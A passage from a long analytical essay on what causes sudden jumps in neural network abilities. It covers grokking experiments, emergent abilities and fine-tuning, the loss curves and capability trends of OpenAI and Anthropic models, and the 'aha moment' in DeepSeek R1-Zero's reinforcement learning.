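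The starting weights are thus an engineered cause of grokking in these experiments, but the formula only partly explains it. In a network that predicts properties of molecules, enlarging the starting weights produced a late drop in test loss even without weight decay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that networks grokked at almost the same weight size whatever the share of training data. But that size rose from about 49 to 63 when the weight decay was cut to a tenth, so it is not a fixed threshold. *Deep Grokking* (2024) found that the weight sizes of two networks trained on different amounts of data followed nearly the same curve, even though the networks generalised differently.

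Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) found a clearer counterexample in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 using plain gradient descent without weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew.

They attribute the delay to lazy learning, in which a network fits its data while its internal features hardly change. For small movements of the weights, the output is approximately

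f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + slope at w₀ × (w − w₀)

A network in this regime can only recombine the features it started with. These may be enough to fit the training examples, but not to generalise. Later, the network enters the rich regime, where it learns new features.

The simplest way to make a network lazier is to multiply its output by a constant, α. The weights then need to move only 1/α as far to produce a given change in the output. When Kumar and colleagues reduced α without changing the size of the starting weights, grokking gradually disappeared, both on handwritten digits and in Nanda's transformer. Larger starting weights also make a network lazier, which would explain why Liu and colleagues' method worked.

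Kumar and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that laziness controls the delay. But their account doesn't give the time or amount of data needed for the transition, and they leave open how it works with optimisers such as Adam.

### When rounding stops learning

A network that tends to generalise may still fail to do so if the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that this happens in networks trained on arithmetic without weight decay.

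The usual loss depends on the exponentials of the logits. If the correct logit is about 17 higher than another, the other's exponential is roughly 0.00000004 times as large. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding it to the larger exponential leaves the larger one unchanged. The same happens in 64-bit arithmetic at a gap of about 37. Once the exponentials of all the wrong answers are lost to rounding in this way, the computed loss is exactly zero, and so is the gradient that would strengthen the right answer. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

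Networks reach such gaps because scaling up every logit lowers the loss without changing any answer. After the network has fitted its training data, most of the gradient points in roughly this direction. Prieto and colleagues intervened at several points:

- With 16-bit precision in the loss calculation, learning stopped earlier, and with 64-bit precision it stopped later.
- Setting the same gradients to zero by hand stopped generalisation in much the same way.
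- Replacing the exponentials with a function that grows more slowly, which they call StableMax, produced grokking without weight decay. The weights grew substantially as the network generalised.
- Removing the part of each update that only rescales the weights eliminated the delay. One network answered all unseen questions correctly within 400 steps.

Together these results are unusually good evidence because they separate the effect of rounding, which can prevent generalisation altogether, from that of the growth of the logits, which delays it. The delay also disappeared when Prieto and colleagues made the training data harder to memorise by giving each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own input.

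Numerical precision may also explain the loss spikes that sometimes accompany grokking without weight decay. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that computing just the logits and the loss in 64-bit arithmetic eliminates these spikes. Prieto and colleagues suspect that the spikes can prevent a network from collapsing completely, which might explain some late generalisation in runs with no other safeguard.

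### When weight decay is necessary

The experiments without weight decay seem to contradict one another until their conditions are set side by side.

| Set-up without weight decay | Late generalisation? |
|---|---|
| Power: two-layer transformer, half of a division table, a million steps | Yes |
| Nanda: one-layer transformer, 30% of an addition table | No |
| Nanda: the same, with a fifth or a half of the neurons randomly switched off at each step | Yes |
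| Kumar: two-layer network, squared-error loss, 90% of a smaller addition table | Yes |
| Prieto: network with two hidden layers, 40% of an addition table, usual loss | No |
| Prieto: the same, with StableMax | Yes |

Weight decay is necessary in the second and fifth set-ups but not in the others. The two Prieto rows are the most informative because they differ only in the loss function. Kumar's result fits the same explanation. Under squared error, a logit that overshoots its target raises the loss, so minimising the loss does not make the logits grow indefinitely.

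Weight decay is not sufficient for grokking either. Nanda and colleagues tried six strengths on addition modulo 401, again training on 30 per cent of the pairs, and the network generalised immediately every time. It may have learned the same algorithm as in grokking, but without the delay that defines grokking. The larger table gave the network more than twelve times as many examples, so memorisation had little advantage even at the start.

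"Weight decay causes grokking" also conflates why the network generalised eventually, rather than never, with why it generalised late, rather than at once. In Nanda's set-up, weight decay is a good explanation for the first but a poor one for the second, because more of it shortens the delay. Scarce data, a lazy start and growing logits explain the delay better. A claim about weight decay therefore has to name the alternative outcome. It also has to name the architecture, the loss and the amount of data, because whether weight decay matters depends on the other settings.

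Most of the proposed explanations are compatible once they are limited in this way. Weight decay can favour efficient circuits, keep the logits small and move a network out of the lazy regime in the same run. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) connects two of these ideas by showing mathematically that training first moves quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards a richer one with smaller weights. But switching weight decay off removes all its effects at once, so that experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

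Two claims conflict with the evidence. Shrinking weights cannot be the general cause of grokking, since Kumar's and Prieto's networks grokked while their weights grew. Prieto's network also learned the general method within a few hundred steps when the update was altered, although Varma and colleagues' account might suggest that this method is always slow to learn. I think the slowness comes from the combination of the task and the training rule. A useful next experiment would be to try to cause ungrokking with StableMax and no weight decay. If the network still went back to memorising, weight decay could not be the cause.

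Experiments on grokking need several random seeds. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* describes three apparent findings from single runs, including that running on a graphics processor suppresses grokking and that the number of processor threads determines whether it occurs. None of the three held when the researchers repeated the runs with other seeds.

### Tests in language-model pretraining

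Grokking in the original sense requires training repeatedly on a limited dataset. Nanda and colleagues showed this by training a network to predict repeated sequences of random tokens, a task that induction heads solve. When every step used new sequences, the training and test losses dropped abruptly together. When the network was trained on only 512 sequences, the test loss fell much later than the training loss. Large language models are trained on most of their pretraining text about once, so they are likely to improve suddenly but unlikely to show a long gap between training and test loss.

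In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for a gap between memorisation and generalisation in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training passage as memorised from the point when its loss became and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

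They found no single late jump across all the data. They then grouped training passages by when the model memorised them and test questions by when its answers became consistently correct, and matched groups with similar content. In the matched groups they present, test accuracy rose well after the training loss had levelled off, which they call local grokking.

The grouping weakens this result considerably. If researchers select questions that the model starts to answer consistently at a particular step, accuracy on those questions is bound to rise around that step. The definition of memorisation is also much looser than in arithmetic. Li and colleagues point out that the loss on a passage may become low before the model has trained on it, in which case what they call memorisation may already be generalisation.

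Their other measure compares how passages are routed through OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Li and colleagues listed the experts that each passage used and counted the edits needed to turn one list into another. After memorisation, the lists became more alike. Across checkpoints, the number of edits correlated with test accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98. However, they used only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so each correlation rests on fewer than ten, and any two quantities that move steadily over so few checkpoints will correlate strongly. Nobody altered the routing during training to see whether generalisation changed.

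Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, came closer to the original comparison. They took pairs of sentences differing in one point of grammar and divided them by whether the critical phrase had appeared in a given stretch of pretraining text. For five grammatical phenomena, the model improved on pairs with seen phrases before it improved on pairs with unseen ones. Its internal representations of grammaticality also became better predictors after the later improvement.

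This split gives a real counterpart to training and test data. But phrases that occur in the text are probably more common, and built from more common words, than phrases that don't, so a model might learn them sooner for that reason alone. Deleting a random selection of phrases from the text before training would remove this difference.

These studies show that some abilities in language models generalise late, but not that the cause is the same as in modular arithmetic. Neither study reports interventions that would test this, such as changing the weight decay or output scale to see whether the delay changes as it does in small networks.

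The best place to look for grokking may be training that deliberately repeats data. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), a study of data reuse, performance declined after an early peak and then rose again. The paper describes this pattern only as reminiscent of grokking. A direct test would hold out part of a small dataset, repeat the rest a different number of times in each run, and track the loss on both parts. If the delay in generalisation appeared only with heavy repetition and shortened as the dataset grew, the pattern would much more closely resemble Power's results on the division table.

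## Jumps between models of different size and date

A researcher who studies grokking can change one setting and train the network again. Outsiders can't do that with two released models, which usually differ in size, data, training recipe and date all at once. A company that can afford a larger model also tends to have newer data, a better optimiser and a clearer idea of which tests its customers will look at.

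Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens in 2023, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025. The kind of text also differed. Millidge (2025) suggests in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that Llama 2 would probably beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008 and at predicting internet spam. Hardly anyone tests models on those abilities. Developers have shifted their training data towards the abilities people do test, which explains part of the rise in scores over the years.

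### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer may train a model on many multiple-choice questions or worked mathematics problems, and the model then does better on tests of the same kind. This is training on the test task, which differs from cheating, where a developer trains on the test's own questions.

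They compared more than fifty base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those from before and after November 2023. To separate the effect of date from that of computation, they fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here C is the computation used in training, r is the accuracy expected from guessing, and c is the point where accuracy starts to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are at the same amount of computation. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, an academic exam, and 17 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

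The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved more, and the newer models' advantage was no longer statistically significant. Fine-tuning also weakened the apparent emergence. Without it, MMLU accuracy stays at chance level below a certain amount of computation, c, and rises sharply above it. As the researchers fine-tuned on more data, c moved towards smaller models and accuracy came closer to rising steadily with the logarithm of computation, log C.

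The researchers also compared the models on two other benchmarks, which score a model by the probability it gives to the text of each answer. Newer models had no clear advantage there. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, an advantage appeared, and the practice removed it. Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU therefore came from skill at lettered questions. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a low MMLU score can come from the answer format.

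The mathematics result is more ambiguous because practice on 600,000 problems can teach a model to do arithmetic as well as help it use what it already knows. Equal scores afterwards therefore don't show that the older models had the ability all along. The experiment does show that task data can close the newer models' lead on GSM8K without more parameters or a new architecture.

### Moving the threshold on purpose

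If fine-tuning moves the point at which an ability appears, developers might use it to predict abilities before they emerge. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models too weak to beat guessing on a test, fine-tuned them on different amounts of data for that task, and recorded how capable a model had to be before its score began to rise. With more data, less capable models began to improve. The researchers fitted a curve to these shifts and extended it back to very little data to estimate how capable a model would have to be to improve without fine-tuning.

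They tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, where larger open models were already known to succeed. In some cases, it correctly predicted the rise using only models trained with a quarter of the computation of the first model to show it. That is a small gap, since the training computation of successive generations of models has sometimes differed by a factor of ten or more.

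The result also weakens Wei and colleagues' inference that nobody could have predicted emergent abilities from smaller models. The scores of Snell's small models showed signs of the coming jump only after fine-tuning. Task data is therefore an engineered cause of where the threshold lies.

### Abilities that appear at a level of loss

Model size may be the wrong quantity to plot test scores against. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them at many checkpoints. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, the three sizes fell on nearly the same curve. On several tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The threshold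 remained when they used continuous metrics, so the kind of scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised can't fully explain it.

A smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in a study of a model called Chinchilla, fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

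They fitted it to different text from Du's, so the figures below only illustrate the trade-off.

| Parameters | Tokens needed for a loss of 2.2 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 660 billion |
| 6 billion | 130 billion |
| 32 billion | 56 billion |

If all three models trained on 100 billion tokens, only the largest would pass 2.2, and a plot of ability against size would show a threshold between 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. At 200 billion tokens, the threshold would be between 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters.

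Loss is a better predictor of ability than size, but developers can change it only indirectly, by altering the data, the architecture or the length of training. It is therefore closer to an indicator of ability than a cause. Du and colleagues' curves coincide only because the models share their training text, architecture and tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. A model trained mostly on code could reach the same average loss and be much worse at history.

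Later training completely breaks the link between the base model's loss and the finished model's benchmark performance. The figures below give both, with performance measured by an index of many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces them from Anthropic's discussion of OpenAI's models.

| Model | Base model's loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
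| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rises by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores lower than o1 and o3. A developer may be able to use a loss threshold to judge when a base model is ready to acquire an ability, but the threshold can't explain a jump between two finished models with the same or nearly the same base.

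### Design choices that matter more at scale

All of these comparisons treat design and scale as separate causes, but some design choices have little effect in a small run and a large effect in a big one. In those cases, an improvement can't be divided between design and scale.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained models with and without various inventions of the past decade, using several amounts of computation. They measure an invention's gain by how many times as much computation the older design needs to reach the same loss. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

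Their most striking case is the replacement of the LSTM, an older network that processes text one token at a time, by the modern transformer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a gain of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the gain follows a power law, these two points imply

gain ∝ C^0.42

which means that it grows by about 2.6 times whenever computation grows tenfold. Extending the line to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of about 14,000. Epoch AI quotes over 20,000 from the full data. An exponent of 0.44 instead of 0.42 is enough to make up the difference, so the extrapolated figure is fragile. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, a millionth of the computation to which the line extends.

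The other large gain came from a different way of dividing computation between the model and its data. A 2020 rule put most of any extra computation into a larger model. Under that rule, a thousand times more computation meant about 155 times as many parameters but only 6.5 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about 32 times. The gap between the two rules widens as computation increases, so the saving from the better rule also grows with scale.

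When a large transformer replaces a small LSTM, the share of progress credited to architecture rather than scale again depends on which change is counted first. The transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP but by a factor of thousands at 10^23 FLOP, so it is more useful to report how the gain changes with compute than to give a single share.

Such strong dependence on scale seems to be rare. Gundlach and colleagues report that most of the inventions they tested gave about the same gain at every scale, and that the combined gain from these was less than a factor of 10. A follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, studies a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Improvements there came to a factor of about 1.6 a year and were slightly larger for small models than for large ones. Some of the winning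 tricks, such as particular learning-rate adjustments, probably work only at one model size.

Better data can also help a small model more than a large one. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, using under 30 billion tokens of a newer dataset. The original had probably processed about 100 billion. To match the smallest GPT-2, he needed under 10 billion, about 10 times fewer than the original, compared with 3 or 4 times fewer for the largest model. According to the follow-up, the original models repeated their data many times, which wastes computation, and the newer dataset may resemble HellaSwag, which would amount to training on the test task in another form.

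A design choice whose value grows with scale does not by itself make progress sudden. If computation C doubles every year and the gain is proportional to C^0.42, the gain rises steadily by about a third each year. A jump requires something more, such as a developer skipping several model sizes at once, or adopting an old invention only after its training runs have become large enough to benefit from it. The developer may have rejected that invention years earlier because of small-scale tests.

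### Abilities that developers say they did not train for

Developers sometimes explain a jump themselves. In 2026, Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws, and attributed the model's cybersecurity abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Such a statement is some evidence, because the developer, unlike outsiders, knows which tasks it rewarded. If it is accurate, no training stage aimed at exploitation, and the ability was emergent in the sense that the developer didn't intend it.

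A jump between models in the ability to exploit software flaws can't show that the training data contained nothing relevant. The web contains many descriptions of such flaws, along with the code that exploits them and the patches that fix them. The tasks used in reinforcement learning may also be very similar to exploiting flaws. To repair a program that crashes on certain inputs, a model has to work out which inputs cause the crash and what happens in memory at that moment, which an attacker also needs to know.

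The statement also does not rule out an engineered cause. Suppose Anthropic trained two copies of the same base model, one with the usual coding tasks and one with every debugging task replaced by an equally hard task of another kind. If the second copy were much worse at exploiting flaws, the debugging tasks would be an engineered cause of that ability, even though nobody chose them for that effect.

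Whether the ability appeared suddenly is a separate question, and Snell and colleagues' method would be a good way to answer it. If the previous model could exploit flaws nearly as well after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, it already had most of the ability, and general improvements only made that ability usable without fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model still failed, the new model had made a larger gain. Tests at intermediate checkpoints would then show whether that gain came quickly or built up throughout training.

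A developer's statement that it did not train for an ability also calls for some caution, because the developer may have two reasons to say so. The statement makes a dangerous ability look less like the developer's choice, and it makes the model look more impressive, since general intelligence is better advertising than a specialised dataset.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has tested 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of the company's code, providing a rare series of measurements on one scale. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. These rates correspond to annual increases of 2 and 17 per cent in the typical probability of the correct token. METR now estimates that the decline became four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits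 the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Yet GPT-4.5, a larger model from the middle of that period, had a loss about 0.028 below GPT-4o's, which is more than a year's progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI could therefore already train a model with a lower loss, but later releases went back to a higher one, so the flat stretch of the curve partly reflects which models the company decided to build and sell.

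Some of the curve's shape could also come from the way loss is measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the model's loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens and the model predicts the file exactly as well, the loss per token rises to about 0.95. Real progress between the two models could then be hidden, which would make the early part of the curve too flat. This can't explain a fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

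The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the whole shape may be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the small sample explains the break. It would make individual points unreliable, but all the models are tested on the same text, so much of the error affects them equally.

The improvement may be specific to code, because the sample is code and OpenAI may have increased the share of code in its training data. Raschka mentions that share among the unglamorous settings that may still bring gains. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily improving on anything else. Losses on fiction, law and conversation would show whether the improvement was general.

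If the improvement is general, larger runs, better data and better training methods could all have contributed, and AI systems may have helped to find those methods. Steady growth in computation is not enough to explain a jump, because in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula each doubling of computation lowers the loss by less than the one before. Computation would have to grow faster than before, or something else would have to change.

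#### Two years of research at once

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was late to apply its own research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and, once it had a working recipe, used computing power that was already available. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud came about five or six months before GPT-6.2, which leaves time for another large run if such runs take three or four months, as outsiders estimate.

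METR's two slopes give a rough estimate of how much acceleration this leaves to explain. The loss fell by 0.044 from February 2024 to February 2026, and at the steeper rate it would have fallen by another 0.117 over the nine months to November 2026. The total of 0.161 averages about 0.06 a year over the whole period. If the research had gone into models as it was done, the curve might have had a single slope of about that size, less than three times the slope METR found before the break.

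This account fits the timing well, and Brockman described the model before anyone outside could see the loss curve, so gw did not have to invent an explanation to fit the curve. But the account still rests on timing and on what people in the industry believe. It also doesn't explain why the accumulated research helped so much. Perhaps some of the improvements depended on scale and had shown little benefit until the larger runs began. In that case, neither the research nor the extra computation alone would have produced the drop.

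If the steeper fall in loss came from a backlog of delayed improvements, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, because a backlog can be used up only once. If AI systems have made research permanently faster, the steeper fall should continue. An unreleased internal model already has a lower loss than GPT-6.2. This is weak evidence for a lasting change, though it could also come from the last of the delayed improvements.

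#### Anthropic's curve as a comparison

Other companies' loss curves should bend at about the same time as OpenAI's if the cause affects the whole industry, but not if it is a backlog at OpenAI. Kaplan provided the first comparison on 4 December 2026, when he published Anthropic's losses from its first Claude model onwards. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable.

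Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Anthropic's curve had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This pattern is consistent with a mixture of causes. Something may have helped both companies in 2026, and OpenAI was also catching up.

Larger runs are a less likely explanation at Anthropic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP each, including models that advanced the frontier. His statement allows for exceptions, and it doesn't cover the three unreleased models that the same report describes on Anthropic's loss curve. The latest of these, from November, has a markedly lower loss than its predecessors.

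#### No matching break in capability

Two broad measures of ability, Epoch AI's capability index and METR's own, show no break at that time, although one might be expected if base models began to improve so much faster. In a note of 5 December 2026, three METR researchers proposed that models also differ in how well they use extra output, meaning the text they write while working on an answer. Improvements in this skill can raise test scores while the base model's loss stays the same. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of output before 2026 and mainly from better base models afterwards, with roughly the same total effect on the scores.

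The losses and index scores of GPT-4o and o3 fit the first half of that explanation. The second half is a hypothesis, and METR says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. Researchers could test the explanation by running all the models on the same questions, once with a limit of, say, 500 tokens per answer and once with no limit. If the explanation is right, only the scores with the limit should rise faster after February 2026.

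In Epoch AI's analysis of the earlier acceleration, when reasoning models arrived, only one measure showed no acceleration. It was a machine-learning test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. These limits may explain the result, but Epoch AI notes another possible reason, which is that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on this set-up.

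### The dispute over Anthropic's capability trend

At Anthropic, the capability index is the measure with a clear break, and the cause of that break is disputed. METR examined the company's data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. It concluded that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

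METR's best guess was that AI's contribution to research explained about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause and thought that other factors had probably helped in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. If AI assistance and new training methods each made the other more useful, there is no single correct share.

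The blogger nostalgebraist compares OpenAI and Anthropic and reaches a different conclusion in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up then, but began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. If AI assistance had started to speed up progress in late 2025, the frontier should have accelerated twice and now be advancing at four times its original speed. Instead, each company seems to have accelerated once. Perhaps Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI.

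The contrast with OpenAI is useful because OpenAI's acceleration came before AI agents were capable enough to explain it. But the argument depends heavily on the word "large-scale". Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. oaoage gives index scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 133 for its successor and 140 for 3.7, all with nearly the same loss. A gain of ten points in eight months is about 15 a year, roughly half the pace after October 2025. Reinforcement learning was therefore already raising scores while Anthropic was still on its slower trend. The argument requires that Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning further in late 2025, which the company could confirm or deny by publishing how much computation each model's reinforcement learning used.

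The shape of the break is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit nearly as well with a jump when the Mythos models appeared and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. This could reflect a one-off gain from a new, larger family of models and a smaller, lasting acceleration. METR's finding about computation may not rule out the one-off gain, because a single unusually large run is different from faster growth. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, makes a similar point about a jump on agentic tasks, which rested on one data point and might have come from an increase in computation that the developer could not sustain.

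dprkay lists other candidates. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mention hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. The index itself may be biased towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that, whatever the exact figure, if progress roughly doubled in speed while computation grew no faster than before, extra research effort can help without faster growth in computation. He adds that this does not test scale-dependent methods, because computation was still growing throughout. To test them, a developer would have to hold computation fixed and see whether its researchers still made progress as quickly.

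### Unpublished data that would decide between the accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic already have most of the necessary figures.

| Data | What they would help to decide |
|---|---|
| Computation used to pretrain each model | Whether the 2026 drop follows from larger runs. Raschka has asked OpenAI for the loss plotted against this |
| The date each base model began training, and which models share one | Whether the break is in research or only in the timing of releases |
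| Loss per character on several kinds of text, with the share of each kind in training | Whether the drop is a general improvement, an effect of the tokenizer or extra practice on code |
| The date each improvement was ready and the date a large run first used it | Whether two years of delayed research arrived together |
| Small and large test runs for each improvement | Which improvements depend on scale |
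| Computation used for each model's reinforcement learning | Whether Anthropic's acceleration repeats OpenAI's from 2024 |
| Scores with a fixed limit on output | Whether better use of output hid the change in base models |
| The non-AI factors that Anthropic redacted | How much of its acceleration AI assistance has to explain |

Even this would not measure how recipe and scale interact. For OpenAI's break, the most direct experiment would be to train one model using the early 2025 recipe with late 2026 compute, and another using the late 2026 recipe with early 2025 compute. Together with the two existing models, these would cover all four combinations. The second run would need less compute and would be informative on its own. If its loss came close to that of the late 2026 model, little of the improvement would be left to attribute to scale.

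## Sudden changes during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the gap in test scores between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, whose base models have nearly the same loss. OpenAI has not released the checkpoints in between, so outsiders can't tell whether the scores rose steadily or in a jump. The Chinese company DeepSeek published far more about a similar model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and described a moment in training when the model seemed to start reasoning in a new way.

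### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, using only reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step used 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. It earned one reward for a correct final answer and another, equally weighted, for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The developers skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples because they suspected that human methods would limit what the model could find for itself.

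Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work or tried a second approach. DeepSeek counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that they gradually became five to seven times as frequent. But "wait", one of the ten, was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one answer from partway through training, the model interrupted its algebra and wrote of an "aha moment", and DeepSeek uses that phrase for the sudden rise of "wait".

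The training schedule may explain some of these changes. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy and answer length both jumped as a result, although it elsewhere attributes the growth in thinking time "solely" to the model's own adaptation. A limit can matter because an answer that is cut off before its conclusion earns no reward for accuracy. The model therefore learns to avoid very long answers, even when they would help, and a higher limit removes that penalty.

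The higher limit is the likely engineered cause of the jump at step 8,200. It may not have caused the spikes in "wait", because "after step 8,000" could mean step 8,050, before the limit changed. The log contains other possible causes. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model, an earlier copy of the model that training penalises it for straying from. Every step in the run is within 200 steps of one of these replacements, so a change happening that close to one is not evidence that the replacement caused it.

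Forking the run at step 8,000 and continuing one branch with the old limit and the other with the new one would show how much of the change depends on the limit. This would be cheap compared with pretraining experiments. DeepSeek puts the cost of the whole run at $202,000, so the last 2,400 steps would cost about $47,000 per branch at the average cost per step, and somewhat more because later answers are longer.

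### Self-correction in the base model

The "aha moment" is less impressive because the base model already showed signs of correcting itself. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some of its answers, and in one it wrote that it was overthinking and would try again. Because such words can appear without any self-correction, the researchers checked keyword matches against the judgement of another language model.

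R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model on the same questions, so reinforcement learning seems to have made an existing habit more common. This is consistent with DeepSeek's counts, because a word can be rare at the start of a run without being absent. The remaining question is why the habit became more common when it did, rather than where it came from.

It is also unclear how much self-reflection helps. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without. This is only weak evidence that reflection is useless, because a model probably reflects more often on hard questions. A fairer test would stop an answer just before the word "wait", have the model finish it many times with and without the word, and compare how often each version is correct.

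In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for an "aha moment" in a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on puzzles in which it had to work out which characters were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. Over 1,000 steps, the average answer grew almost linearly from 500 to 2,000 tokens. Words such as "check" and "verify" became gradually more common over the first 1,800 steps. The model already showed some reflection and verification by step 10. Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning probably involves no sudden "aha moment".

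Their settings stayed constant, including a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, so the absence of a jump fits the idea that R1-Zero's jump came from the change in its token limit. But the two runs also differ in size, task and algorithm. Xie's model had already had instruction training, though a version that started from the base model had nearly identical training curves. More seriously, the word counts can't rule out a late jump, because they cover only the first half of a 3,600-step run, and R1-Zero's spikes came more than three quarters of the way through its run.

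Word counts are also a crude measure of reasoning. In Logic-RL, answers containing "verify" earned higher rewards than answers without it, but answers containing "recheck" earned lower ones. Rewards were also higher with "re-evaluate" and lower with "reevaluate", even though the two spellings mean the same thing. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model may work better with the spelling that appeared more often in its pretraining data.

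### Longer answers from a division

Developers often treat growing answers as a sign that a model is learning to think for longer. Part of the growth can come from the arithmetic of the training algorithm. DeepSeek used GRPO, which compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If answer i earns reward r, its advantage is

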